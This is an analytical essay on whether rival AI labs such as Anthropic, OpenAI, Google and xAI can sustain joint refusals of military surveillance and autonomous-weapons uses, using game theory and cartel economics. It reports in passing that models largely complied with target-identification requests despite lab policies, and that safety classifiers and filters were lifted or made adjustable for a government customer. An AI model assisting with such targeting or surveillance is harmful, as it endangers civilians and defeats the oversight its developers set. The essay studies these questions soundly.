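# Can competing AI labs jointly refuse a use of their models and hold to it?

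## What a coordinated refusal is

In a coordinated refusal, several competing AI labs decide to prohibit the same use of their models or turn away the same customer, and each lab counts on the others to refuse too. The labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. The main American labs are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX.

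The largest government buyer discussed here is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War and most people call the Pentagon. It buys for the armed services and for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2025 all four labs agreed to build military prototypes for it, according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), and OpenAI's deal alone was worth up to $200 million over two years. On 1 May 2026 the department announced further agreements for its classified networks. The eight suppliers listed in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and a startup, Reflection; Anthropic is not among them.

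The reason is the any-lawful-use clause, which lets the customer use a model for any legal purpose, with no further limits set by the lab. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to write the clause into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026).

Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms without exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. These were red lines, meaning limits that a lab says it will not give up for any contract. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

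### Terms, deployment and training

A lab can refuse a use through its terms of service, how it deploys the model, or what it trains the model to decline. People often conflate these, which causes much confusion.

Terms are the plainest way to refuse a use. A lab publishes a usage policy for its customers in general and negotiates separate contracts with large ones. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, lets the company agree to different restrictions with some government customers, based on their public mission and legal powers. Terms alone don't prevent a forbidden use. The lab can end the contract if a customer breaks them, but it has to find out first. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* argues that it never will, because no company can audit what happens inside classified military work. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*,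 one anonymous source close to the negotiations doubted that Anthropic could see enough of what the Pentagon did with Claude, and another insisted that it could.

Deployment covers where the model runs and who watches it. The fullest public example is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), under which OpenAI keeps its models on cloud servers and off "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate programs that screen for forbidden uses, and keeps the right to update them. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the customer. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, so a cloud-only contract rules such weapons out. That reasoning holds for a drone that has lost its radio link but is less convincing for one that still has it, since a model on a distant server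 can also pick targets out of a video feed.

This route may have narrowed since. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies must now ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval. A stricter classifier is a modification on an ordinary reading, so a lab might need its customer's permission to enforce a limit against that customer.

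Developers can also train a model to decline certain requests, and it then declines them whether or not anyone at the lab is monitoring its use. Biddle obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the phrase comes from an early draft, that the company rejected it and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer first told Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

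Labs also find it hard to specify in advance what a model will decline. One of Axios' sources conceded that the labs do not fully understand how their models will respond in some situations, or why. A model may also do what its lab's policy forbids. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that current models mostly complied with requests to identify targets, and that no classifier blocked any of the requests.

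OpenAI has used these distinctions against its rivals. It wrote that other labs had reduced the safeguards on their models in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, whereas its own agreement had protection at every level. But Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, at a time when Claude was the only model on the classified ones.

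### Refusing a customer and refusing a use

Anthropic has refused both customers and uses. It stopped selling to firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. That was a refusal of customers, because it ruled out anything those firms might want to do with Claude. With the Pentagon, Anthropic refused two uses but wanted to keep the customer. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the work Claude was already doing there, and asked to continue it.

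Google's refusal covered a single project. Tom's Hardware reported that, after an internal ethics review, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, and that it later extended Gemini to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

Refusing a use is easier on everyone involved than refusing a customer, but much harder to check. Labs trying to hold a refusal together can usually learn whether a rival sells to a given customer, but a forbidden use happens inside the customer's offices, where they are less likely to see it. A buyer can also erase the distinction between the two. The Pentagon said it would contract only with labs that accepted any lawful use, so a lab that refused two uses lost the whole customer.

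Red lines can also be conditional. Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons because present systems are not reliable enough, and he allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. If Anthropic dropped that ban after the technology improved, it would be acting consistently with its stated reason, but other labs that shared the ban might still call it a betrayal.

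### Alone, in parallel, on condition, by agreement

A refusal is unilateral if it does not depend on what other labs do. Anthropic's refusal was unilateral. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon's threats did not change the company's position, and he offered to help move the work smoothly to another provider. A lab relying on its rivals to refuse would be unlikely to make that offer.

In a parallel refusal, several labs reach the same position separately, with no understanding between them. On 27 February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI shared "the few red lines" with Anthropic and that other companies "independently agree with" them (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*). The word "independently" is important because the companies had made no promises to one another.

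A conditional refusal lasts only as long as others refuse. Suppose a lab announces that it will keep its models out of autonomous weapons until a rival supplies a model for them, and will then reconsider. The refusal is sincere, but a single sale by a rival can end it. More than 200 Google and OpenAI staff described this pressure in an open letter, covered in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), that accused the Pentagon of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They added that the tactic works only if no company knows where the others stand.

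In an agreed refusal, the labs decide among themselves to refuse. The signatories of the same letter asked for something like this when they hoped, as quoted in The Decoder, that their leaders would "stand together" and continue to refuse. Just Security argued that because only a few frontier models exist, the labs have leverage over even a very large buyer, but only if they use it together. An agreed refusal is also the kind most exposed to competition law because, according to ProMarket, section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits group boycotts.

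An agreed refusal is always coordinated, and a unilateral one never is. Conditional refusals become coordinated when several labs each make their refusal depend on what the others do, even if the labs have never spoken. Parallel refusals are easily mistaken for coordinated ones, because the two look the same from outside until somebody offers a contract. In the week that Altman endorsed Anthropic's red lines, his memo to staff also made clear that OpenAI was seeking its own deal for classified work. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could replace Anthropic through such a deal. This did not contradict the endorsement, because Altman had said what OpenAI would refuse, not that it would leave Anthropic's business alone.

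### How a refusal fails

A coordinated refusal fails most obviously when a member lab accepts a contract for the use it had refused. Economists who study cartels call this defection. Here the term also covers a less visible kind, in which a member keeps the wording of its restriction but interprets it more loosely.

Google's classified contract, as the press has described it, shows how a company can loosen a refusal. According to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, the parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. They also agreed that Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and that it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, the ban is still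 in the contract, but Google has given up both means it might have used to enforce it.

A ban can also loosen if its wording ties it to other rules. The contract language that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". Where none of these requires human control, the restriction doesn't apply. In a July letter to Hegseth, US senator Warren (2026) stated that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. That leaves department policy, and Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* objects that the department can change many of its own rules whenever it likes. The June memorandum directs the secretary to issue a new directive on autonomy in weapons.

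OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot widen the permitted uses. The contract does cite the existing weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the reference to "Department policy" in the sentence on human control has no date, so the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that it includes later policies. Contract terms can also become stricter. Within days of the announcement, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased data, which was the gap in the law that Amodei had singled out. The addition covers deliberate and intentional surveillance, and Warren asked the department whether its contracts would still allow incidental surveillance.

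A refusal can also fail while every member keeps to it, if an outsider, meaning a capable supplier that never joined, provides the use. xAI is the clearest American example. Axios reported that by February 2026 xAI had told the Pentagon it would accept "all lawful use" at any level of classification. Other outsiders are not subject to pressure from American opinion. The Council on Foreign Relations counted five major Chinese models released in a single month during the dispute, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. The Pentagon is not going to buy those models, but a government elsewhere that wanted to read its citizens' messages might.

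### What it means for a refusal to survive

Each failure gives a test of whether a refusal has held. A refusal holds fully if no member signs a contract for the refused use, nobody supplies that use, and the members' terms keep their original meaning. It can pass some of these tests and fail others.

Suppose three labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, all refuse to let an interior ministry run their models over citizens' private messages. The ministry offers each of them a large contract. For two years, none of them signs, and none rewrites or reinterprets its policy. Then a small company outside the refusal adapts a model whose weights anyone can download, and sells the ministry a system that reads the messages. All three labs kept to their refusal, but it did not prevent the surveillance.

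How bad that outcome is depends on why the labs refused. A lab that mainly wanted to avoid taking part in the surveillance has got what it wanted, but one that wanted to prevent the surveillance has failed. Any lab that gave up revenue because it believed the refusal would work has also failed by its own standards. Amodei's statement reflects both motives to some extent. Amodei's warnings about surveillance concern its effect on American liberties, whoever supplied the software. On weapons, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk, which concerns Anthropic's own conduct.

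It can be hard to establish whether any lab has supplied a refused use. An official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other labs' models. The move shows how quickly a buyer can replace a supplier, but not that anyone has supplied mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defence officials had said they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or of deploying such weapons soon. As of Warren's letter, the department had told Congress little about the eight agreements except that they allow lawful operational use, and the work is secret.

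## What a defector gains and what it undoes

A secret shared by four people stays secret only if all four keep it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) calls this kind of benefit a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone enjoys only as much of it as the smallest contributor provides. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, so that a generous neighbour could make up for a stingy one. At the other extreme is the best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts. A vaccine is roughly like that, since the world needs only one team to find it.

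Withholding AI from a particular use is a weakest-link good, because one capable supplier is enough to defeat it. For an interior ministry that wants to read its citizens' messages, supply is a best-shot good, because the ministry gets the best model that any lab will sell it.

Hirshleifer's prediction that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods does not carry over to AI labs, because a lab that breaks a joint refusal gains a contract, which is worth most when no other lab has signed. His prediction rests on the fact that nobody can shirk and count on others to fill the gap. Someone who neglects one link of a chain, for example, saves a little effort but loses the chain. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the predicted pattern in experiments, with the least free riding on weakest-link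 goods.

### Four labs and one contract

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar have a fourth rival, Dogwood, and the ministry offers a contract worth 200, split equally among the labs that sign. Each signer suffers a reputational loss, R, as customers and staff leave. If any lab signs, all four labs also suffer a harm, H, perhaps because the public turns against the whole industry, or because their leaders wanted to prevent the surveillance and failed. A lone signer gets 200 − R − H, and two signers get 100 − R − H each. If nobody signs, everyone gets 0.

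The table gives one lab's payoff from signing and from refusing, depending on how many of the other three sign. In the low-cost case R is 30 and H is 60. In the high-cost case R is 80 and H is 150.

| Other labs that sign | Low-cost: sign | Low-cost: refuse | High-cost: sign | High-cost: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −60 | −130 | −150 |
| 2 | −23 | −60 | −163 | −150 |
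| 3 | −40 | −60 | −180 | −150 |

The low-cost case is a prisoner's dilemma. Signing beats refusing in every row, whatever the other labs do, so all four sign and each ends up at −40. If all four had refused, each would have had 0.

In the high-cost case, a lab that signs alone loses 30, so it refuses as long as the other three do. Suppose Dogwood signs anyway, because it misjudges the backlash or badly needs the cash. Every lab then suffers the harm of 150, and Cedar can't undo it by refusing. Cedar therefore weighs only its share of the contract, 100, against its reputation cost, 80, and signs. A third lab would get about 67, less than the same reputation cost of 80, so it refuses. The defection stops at two labs, and neither gains by withdrawing. All four labs, including the two that signed, end up far below 0.

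Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Refusing is each lab's best choice if it expects the others to refuse, and may not be if it doesn't. (In the textbook version everyone defects in the bad outcome. Here the shrinking shares stop it halfway.)

The first lab to defect has to weigh the whole contract against R and H together. Its defection removes H, the best reason the others had for refusing, so each later defector weighs its share of the contract against R alone.

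In the high-cost case, suppose Alder believes that either the other three labs will all refuse or exactly one of them will sign. Alder does better by refusing if it puts the chance that they all refuse above 40%. At exactly 40%, signing and refusing both have an expected payoff of −90. Refusing can therefore be the better choice even when Alder thinks a rival will probably sign. In the low-cost case, no amount of trust is enough, because Alder gains by signing even when it is certain that everyone else will refuse.

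Two changes to the high-cost case would break the refusal. The ministry could raise its offer to 235, so that a lone signer gains 5 instead of losing 30. Or a fifth supplier that cares about neither cost could sign, and one of the four would then gain by joining it, since half of 200 exceeds 80. Among the American labs, xAI is roughly such a supplier.

A defection would spread further if the reputation cost fell as more labs signed. The cost may well fall, because customers can't leave every lab at once. If R dropped in even steps from 80 for the first signer to 40 for the fourth, still no lab would want to sign first, but once one had, the other three would follow.

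### Whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe competition between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the label to the pace of AI development, because everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. By then, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone.

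Whether the label fits depends on the payoffs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks. Each country chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The winner receives A and the loser receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If one or both accelerate, both lose an amount, c, to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

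Suppose both labs are going at the normal pace and one considers accelerating. Accelerating would raise its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than coming second. The lab therefore gains by accelerating if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than the catastrophe cost c, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, it is a coordination game, and mutual restraint is stable. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting c, is 0.25 × 80 = 20. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and a coordination game if c is 30.

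The cost c works just like H. One country's acceleration imposes all of it, so once a rival has accelerated, c no longer gives the other country any reason to hold back, and it does better to accelerate too. Each country therefore needs to know that the other is holding back, which is why Abraham and colleagues put great weight on verification. They list many simplifications, including that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, and that a second country accelerating adds nothing to the danger.

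The calculation can also include the chance of catastrophe directly. Suppose a player values winning at 1 and a catastrophe at −9, nothing happens if nobody builds the technology, and a lone builder either wins or causes the catastrophe. Building alone is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as winning is good should hold back if the chance is above 1%, provided that the others do too.

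So the people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma and the people who deny it disagree mostly about how much a defector would harm itself. An assurance game is a reasonable description of a race to build technology that might kill everyone, including its builders, at least for those who take the danger seriously. It doesn't fit the refusal of a surveillance contract, because the harm falls mainly on the citizens whose messages the ministry reads, and the lab bears only a small part of it. With H at 60, the damage to a lab's reputation would have to exceed 140 before it no longer gained by signing alone. Most refused uses are therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma than the race is. Labs that expect to face each other repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma by threatening to retaliate, but a single contract doesn't give them that chance.

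### "Someone else will"

The best-known excuse for defecting is that refusing is pointless. British politicians have used it to defend arms sales. As Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman recount in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Tony Blair argued in 2002, and Boris Johnson in 2016, that if Britain stopped supplying the weapons, somebody else would step in. Applied to AI, this replaceability argument needs five premises:

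1. Another capable lab is willing to supply the use.
2. Its model would do the job as well.
3. It would be ready as soon.
4. The buyer would pay no more.
5. The refusing lab cares only about whether the use happens, not about its own part in it.

If all five are true, a refusal costs the lab money and changes nothing. But people usually show only that another supplier is willing and assume the rest.

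Even a lab's willingness to sign can depend on what it believes about the other labs. In the high-cost case, no lab wants to be the only signer, so as long as everyone refuses, the claim that someone else would sign is false. But if Alder and Birch each wrongly believe that the other would sign, both may sign, and each will then think it was right about the other. If an outsider has already agreed to supply the use, as xAI had agreed to any lawful use, that claim is true whatever the labs believe.

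Substitutes are rarely perfect. The Pentagon, for instance, needed months to move most of its classified work off Claude. A refusal achieves more when it comes from a leading lab. A buyer refused by the best lab has to settle for the second best, but one refused by the fourth-best lab loses almost nothing if the other three are willing. So the premise that a rival's model would do as well is more convincing from a lab at the back of the field than from the leader.

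A delay can be valuable even if the replacement is eventually just as good. If a surveillance system does 10 units of harm a month and a refusal delays it by six months, the refusal prevents 60 units, and a legislature or court may act in that time. But a lab can give up this benefit. Amodei's offer of a smooth handover was considerate towards soldiers who relied on Claude, but it shortened any delay that Anthropic's refusal might have caused.

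The use also becomes more expensive when fewer labs are willing to do the work. If four labs would each do it for anything above 30, the ministry can make them bid against each other and pay little more than 30. If only one lab is willing, it can ask for nearly everything the work is worth to the ministry, perhaps 200. A police department might drop the plan at that price, though the Pentagon probably would not. The defector receives the higher price, so the more a refusal raises it, the more a lab earns by breaking the refusal.

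The last premise, about the lab's motives, is false for a lab that mainly wants no part in the surveillance. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, describe this as a difference in bracketing. A supplier that brackets narrowly counts only the harm its own sales do, while one that brackets broadly counts all the harm that occurs. The replaceability argument applies only to the broad bracketer, so it makes no sense for a lab to announce a red line as a limit on its own conduct and then drop it because a rival has crossed it.

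Refusing is still not always worthwhile. An imperfect substitute, a short delay and a higher price may add up to a small benefit, and the lost contract may be large. But even a small benefit has to be weighed against the loss, and the replaceability argument depends on there being no benefit.

### How people behave when they are replaceable

Economists have tested whether people actually use this excuse. In the most famous experiment, published in 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people a choice between taking €10 and saving a healthy mouse that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, after showing them how it would die. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted €10 or less.

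Other participants traded in pairs, with a buyer and a seller bargaining over €20 for ten rounds. A mouse's life was at stake each time they agreed on a split. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. When Falk and Szech put seven buyers and nine sellers in one market, the share rose to 76% and the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Falk thought replaceability was part of the reason. In a University of Bonn release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), he summed up the excuse as "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

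But Falk and Szech's design was flawed because the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested the two differences separately. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs that paid for a leprosy patient's surgery, and had people choose between the donation and up to 20 francs for themselves. They found much the same gap as Falk and Szech, with 41% of those who decided alone, once, willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less, against 75% of those who traded for ten rounds. But the gap came from repetition rather than trading. The figure was 42% in a market that lasted only one round, and 69% among people who decided alone ten times, which did not differ significantly from the ten-round market's 75%.

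About 60% of the people who made the decision alone ten times changed their price at least once. Of those who did, 42% would take 10 francs or less in their most principled round, and 89% would in their least principled round. Labs also receive repeated offers, and accepting one is enough to break a refusal.

In another experiment, buyers could get what they wanted without causing harm. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, found that many buyers and sellers persistently gave up money to avoid the harm. In the market described in an earlier version, Bartling and Weber's 2013 working paper of the same title, six firms sold to five consumers over 24 rounds. Harmful and harmless products were each worth 50 to the consumer. The harmful one cost nothing to make but took 60 from a bystander, while the harmless one cost 10 to make. Pure self-interest would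 have driven the harmless product out, but it made up about 45% of sales, and adding more competing firms did not reduce that share.

The result is encouraging for labs that sell to the public, whose customers might pay a little more for a supplier with principles. It doesn't help much with a ministry that wants surveillance, because there is no harmless version of what it wants to buy. In the study, each harmless purchase also spared one bystander whatever everybody else bought, whereas a lab's refusal protects nobody if another lab makes the sale, since one sale exposes everyone.

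Ziegler and colleagues (2020) tested the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade a single unit. In another, each could trade up to three, with the whole market scaled up to match, so holding back still reduced the total. In a third, any one person could serve the entire market, so holding back did not reduce the total. The share of people who tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing was 16% in the first market, 32% in the second, and 83% in the third.

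People in the fully replaceable market rated the trades about as inappropriate as people in the other markets did. Trading was just as heavy when Ziegler and colleagues grouped together only people with middling moral scruples, so a few unscrupulous traders were not doing all the business. The traders also came away too pessimistic about one another's morals, roughly as labs do when they misjudge their rivals in the assurance game, except that here the experimenters had built in the replaceability.

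*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) suggests that a clear norm can stop people using the excuse. In the 2017 version, people did not use it for an act that a social norm condemned, but were more inclined to use it where no norm existed. Ziegler and colleagues found people ignoring a norm they acknowledged, so the evidence is mixed. All these experiments involved small sums and anonymous individuals, whereas a lab has a board, a workforce and a name to protect. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the excuse is tempting than of how often a company will give in to it.

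### Whether competition wears ethics down

More competition between labs may not weaken their principles. Dewatripont and Tirole argue that competition has two opposing effects, even for sellers whose customers prefer unethical suppliers. A principled firm loses more customers to its rivals, but prices and profit margins also fall, so each lost customer is worth less. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that these effects cancel out exactly if firms care about harm in proportion to how much they sell, the cost of behaving better also rises in proportion to sales, and prices are flexible. Flexible prices matter because a principled seller can then win back a disappointed buyer with a discount.

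The Pentagon left no room for a discount, so Anthropic could not have kept its two exceptions by charging less. Where prices cannot adjust, Dewatripont and Tirole reach the familiar result that competition weakens ethics when buyers prefer unethical sellers. They also find that highly ethical firms imitate their less ethical rivals if following their principles would mean running at a loss. Ponthière and Stevens (2025), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, go further and argue that competition drives the most ethical suppliers out. Dewatripont and Tirole would shelter highly ethical firms from competitive pressure while keeping competition policy as strict as it is.

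Secrecy adds a further problem. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, suppose that customers can see how ethical an industry is on average but not how ethical each firm is. If customers value ethics, one firm's good behaviour then improves the reputation of all of them, and with four firms it gets only a quarter of the reward. The more firms there are, the less each one bothers. Colluding doesn't help in their model, since the public still can't tell the firms apart. Classified work comes close to this situation. People outside cannot see which lab's restrictions the Pentagon actually observes, so a lab that enforces its own strictly will get little public credit for it. (If customers prefer unethical firms, the effect reverses, and competition makes firms behave better.)

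### Refusals that pay the refuser

Labs also cut off customers they catch copying their models, and they share signals that help one another detect it. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers.

Each lab has its own reason to cut off a customer who copies its model, so several labs may refuse the same customer without coordinating. Suppose a copier pays Alder 10 in fees and later uses the copied model to take 40 of Alder's sales. Alder is 30 better off if it cuts the copier off, whether or not Birch does the same. If the copier then goes to Birch, Birch faces the same loss. A lab that serves the copier bears the loss itself, so no lab needs a promise from the others before it refuses. With the surveillance contract, however, a lab that defects keeps its share of the money, and most of the harm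 falls on people outside the industry.

Sharing signals is a little harder. A copier can spread its requests over several labs so that none of them notices anything odd, and the labs may only see the pattern if they share what they have seen. Each would like to receive the others' warnings without revealing much about its own customers or detection methods. Alder may be tempted to stay quiet about an account that is mainly copying Birch, but this doesn't win Alder a contract, and a copier that has learned from Birch will soon compete with Alder too.

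## When an agreement can police itself

A lab that turns down a surveillance contract, unlike one that cuts off a copier, gives up money that a rival can take, and it can't sue the rival for taking it. Firms that fix prices together are in much the same position. Economists have worked out when a price-fixing cartel can last without a court to enforce it, and most of their reasoning applies to refusals too. The large exception is the reward for keeping the agreement.

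### Agree, detect, punish

Firms that act together as one monopolist earn more in total than firms that compete, however many of them there are. The wish to collude therefore can't explain why some cartels last and others fail. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) looked for the explanation in the information firms have about one another. Members have to agree on a price, notice when one of them secretly undercuts it, and respond. Stigler assumed that people must enforce any agreement that a member would profit by breaking. Enforcement depends mainly on detection, because once the others see the lower price they match it, and the cheat has little left to gain.

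The usual test of whether an agreement can enforce itself comes from Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Suppose the same firms meet in every period, and no period is known to be the last. Each firm earns C per period while they all keep the agreement. A firm that breaks it earns D in that period, while the others are still keeping to it. After that, nobody cooperates again, and each firm earns N per period. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a firm gives to a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now.

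Keeping the agreement is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the minimum weight a firm must give to the future for the agreement to hold. Its numerator is what a firm gains immediately by cheating, and its denominator is that gain plus what the firm loses in each period after the agreement collapses.

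In a price cartel of n equal firms, each earns 1/n of the monopoly profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, after which competition drives everyone's profit to zero. The cartel can therefore hold only if δ, the weight firms give next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) point out in their survey, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, that a larger cartel needs more patience because each member has a smaller share to protect.

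A firm that passes the test can keep the agreement but may not. If every firm expects the others to cheat, each does best by cheating too, however patient it is. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) reports that in laboratory experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette, players were more likely to learn to collude when colluding earned them much more and the game was likely to continue.

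### Four labs and a yearly contract

Suppose the interior ministry offers its contract to Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood every year instead of once. In the low-cost case, a lone signer gets 110, each lab gets 0 while all four refuse, and each gets −40 once all four have signed. The critical discount factor is 110/150, or about 0.73. A lab that values next year's money at 10% less than this year's has a discount factor of 0.9, so it would refuse if it believed the others would too.

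The margin is smaller than it looks, because the discount factor must also account for the chance that there is no next round. The ministry could lose its budget, or a new generation of models could disrupt the industry. If that chance is 25% a year, the discount factor falls from 0.9 to about 0.68 and the lab signs the ministry's contract. Long contracts have a similar effect. If the ministry buys for five years at a time, the lab must compare this contract with one five years away, so the discount factor is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59.

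The test also applies to each lab separately, and one seller is enough to defeat the agreement, so it holds only if the least patient lab passes. Evidence from cartels suggests that a firm's own finances affect whether it keeps colluding. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that firms on the verge of bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, while changes in market interest rates had no visible effect. Their later study of American cartels, however, found more break-ups when real interest rates were high. A lab that depends on raising new money every year may resemble the struggling firm more than the average one, even if investors value it highly.

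### The size of the contract

Doubling the size of the market doesn't change whether cheating on a price cartel pays, because the gain from cheating and the loss from the cartel's collapse both double. In the refusal, the damage to a signer's reputation (R) and the harm that any sale does to every lab (H) stay the same as the contract grows. The table keeps R at 30 and H at 60.

| Contract | Lone signer gets | Each gets if all sign | Critical discount factor |
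|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60 | −52.5 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 110 | −40 | 0.73 |
| 300 | 210 | −15 | 0.93 |
| 360 | 270 | 0 | 1 |
| 400 | 310 | 10 | none |

Above 360, all four labs do better if they all sign than if they all refuse, so the threat of collapse doesn't deter them from signing, however patient they are. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, state the general rule that if every player prefers an outcome to the one-shot equilibrium, patient players can sustain that outcome by threatening to fall back on the equilibrium. At 400, the labs no longer prefer joint refusal to the fallback, in which they all sign.

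A single unusually large order also threatens the agreement. Suppose the contract is normally 200 but is 300 this year. A lone signer gets 210 now, while collapse still costs it 40 in each later year, so the critical discount factor rises to 210/250, or 0.84. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner made this argument about cartels in 1986. In their model, which Levenstein and Suslow's survey summarises, a boom makes cheating more tempting, and the cartel has to lower its price until cheating no longer pays. Price wars can therefore break out in good times. Labs have no price to adjust. The closest equivalent would be to narrow the refusal while the large offer stands, for example by allowing surveillance only of foreigners, but a buyer that understood this would make large offers.

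Large orders also arrive rarely and irregularly, which makes them hard to share out. In the American electrical-equipment conspiracy of the 1950s, switchgear makers took turns winning orders under a formula called "phases of the moon", with a new winner every two weeks. Turbine generators didn't suit a formula, because one order could equal a year's sales, so the conspirators had to keep talking. Defence contracts for AI look more like orders for turbine generators than orders for switchgear.

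### Secret contracts

The calculations so far are based on the other labs learning of a defection within a year. If it stays hidden for two years, the defector gains for twice as long before the agreement collapses, and the critical discount factor rises from 0.73 to its square root, 0.86. If the other labs find out within six months, the factor falls to 0.54. The defector may also avoid its reputation cost while the defection is hidden. A signer that defects alone would then get 140 a year instead of 110, and the critical discount factor for two hidden years would be 0.88.

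Stigler explained why a firm cheating on a price agreement would do so with large customers. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret price cut. If the firm gives the cut to 100 small customers, the chance that the rival hears of at least one is 63%, and with 1,000 the rival is almost certain to hear. If the firm gives the cut to one large customer, the chance is still 1%. Stigler therefore expected collusion to work against small buyers even where it failed against large ones.

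He made an exception for governments, which in his day opened sealed bids in public and identified each bidder's price and specifications. He thought there was no better way to catch price-cutters. Classified AI contracts are close to the opposite, since the Pentagon has published little about their terms.

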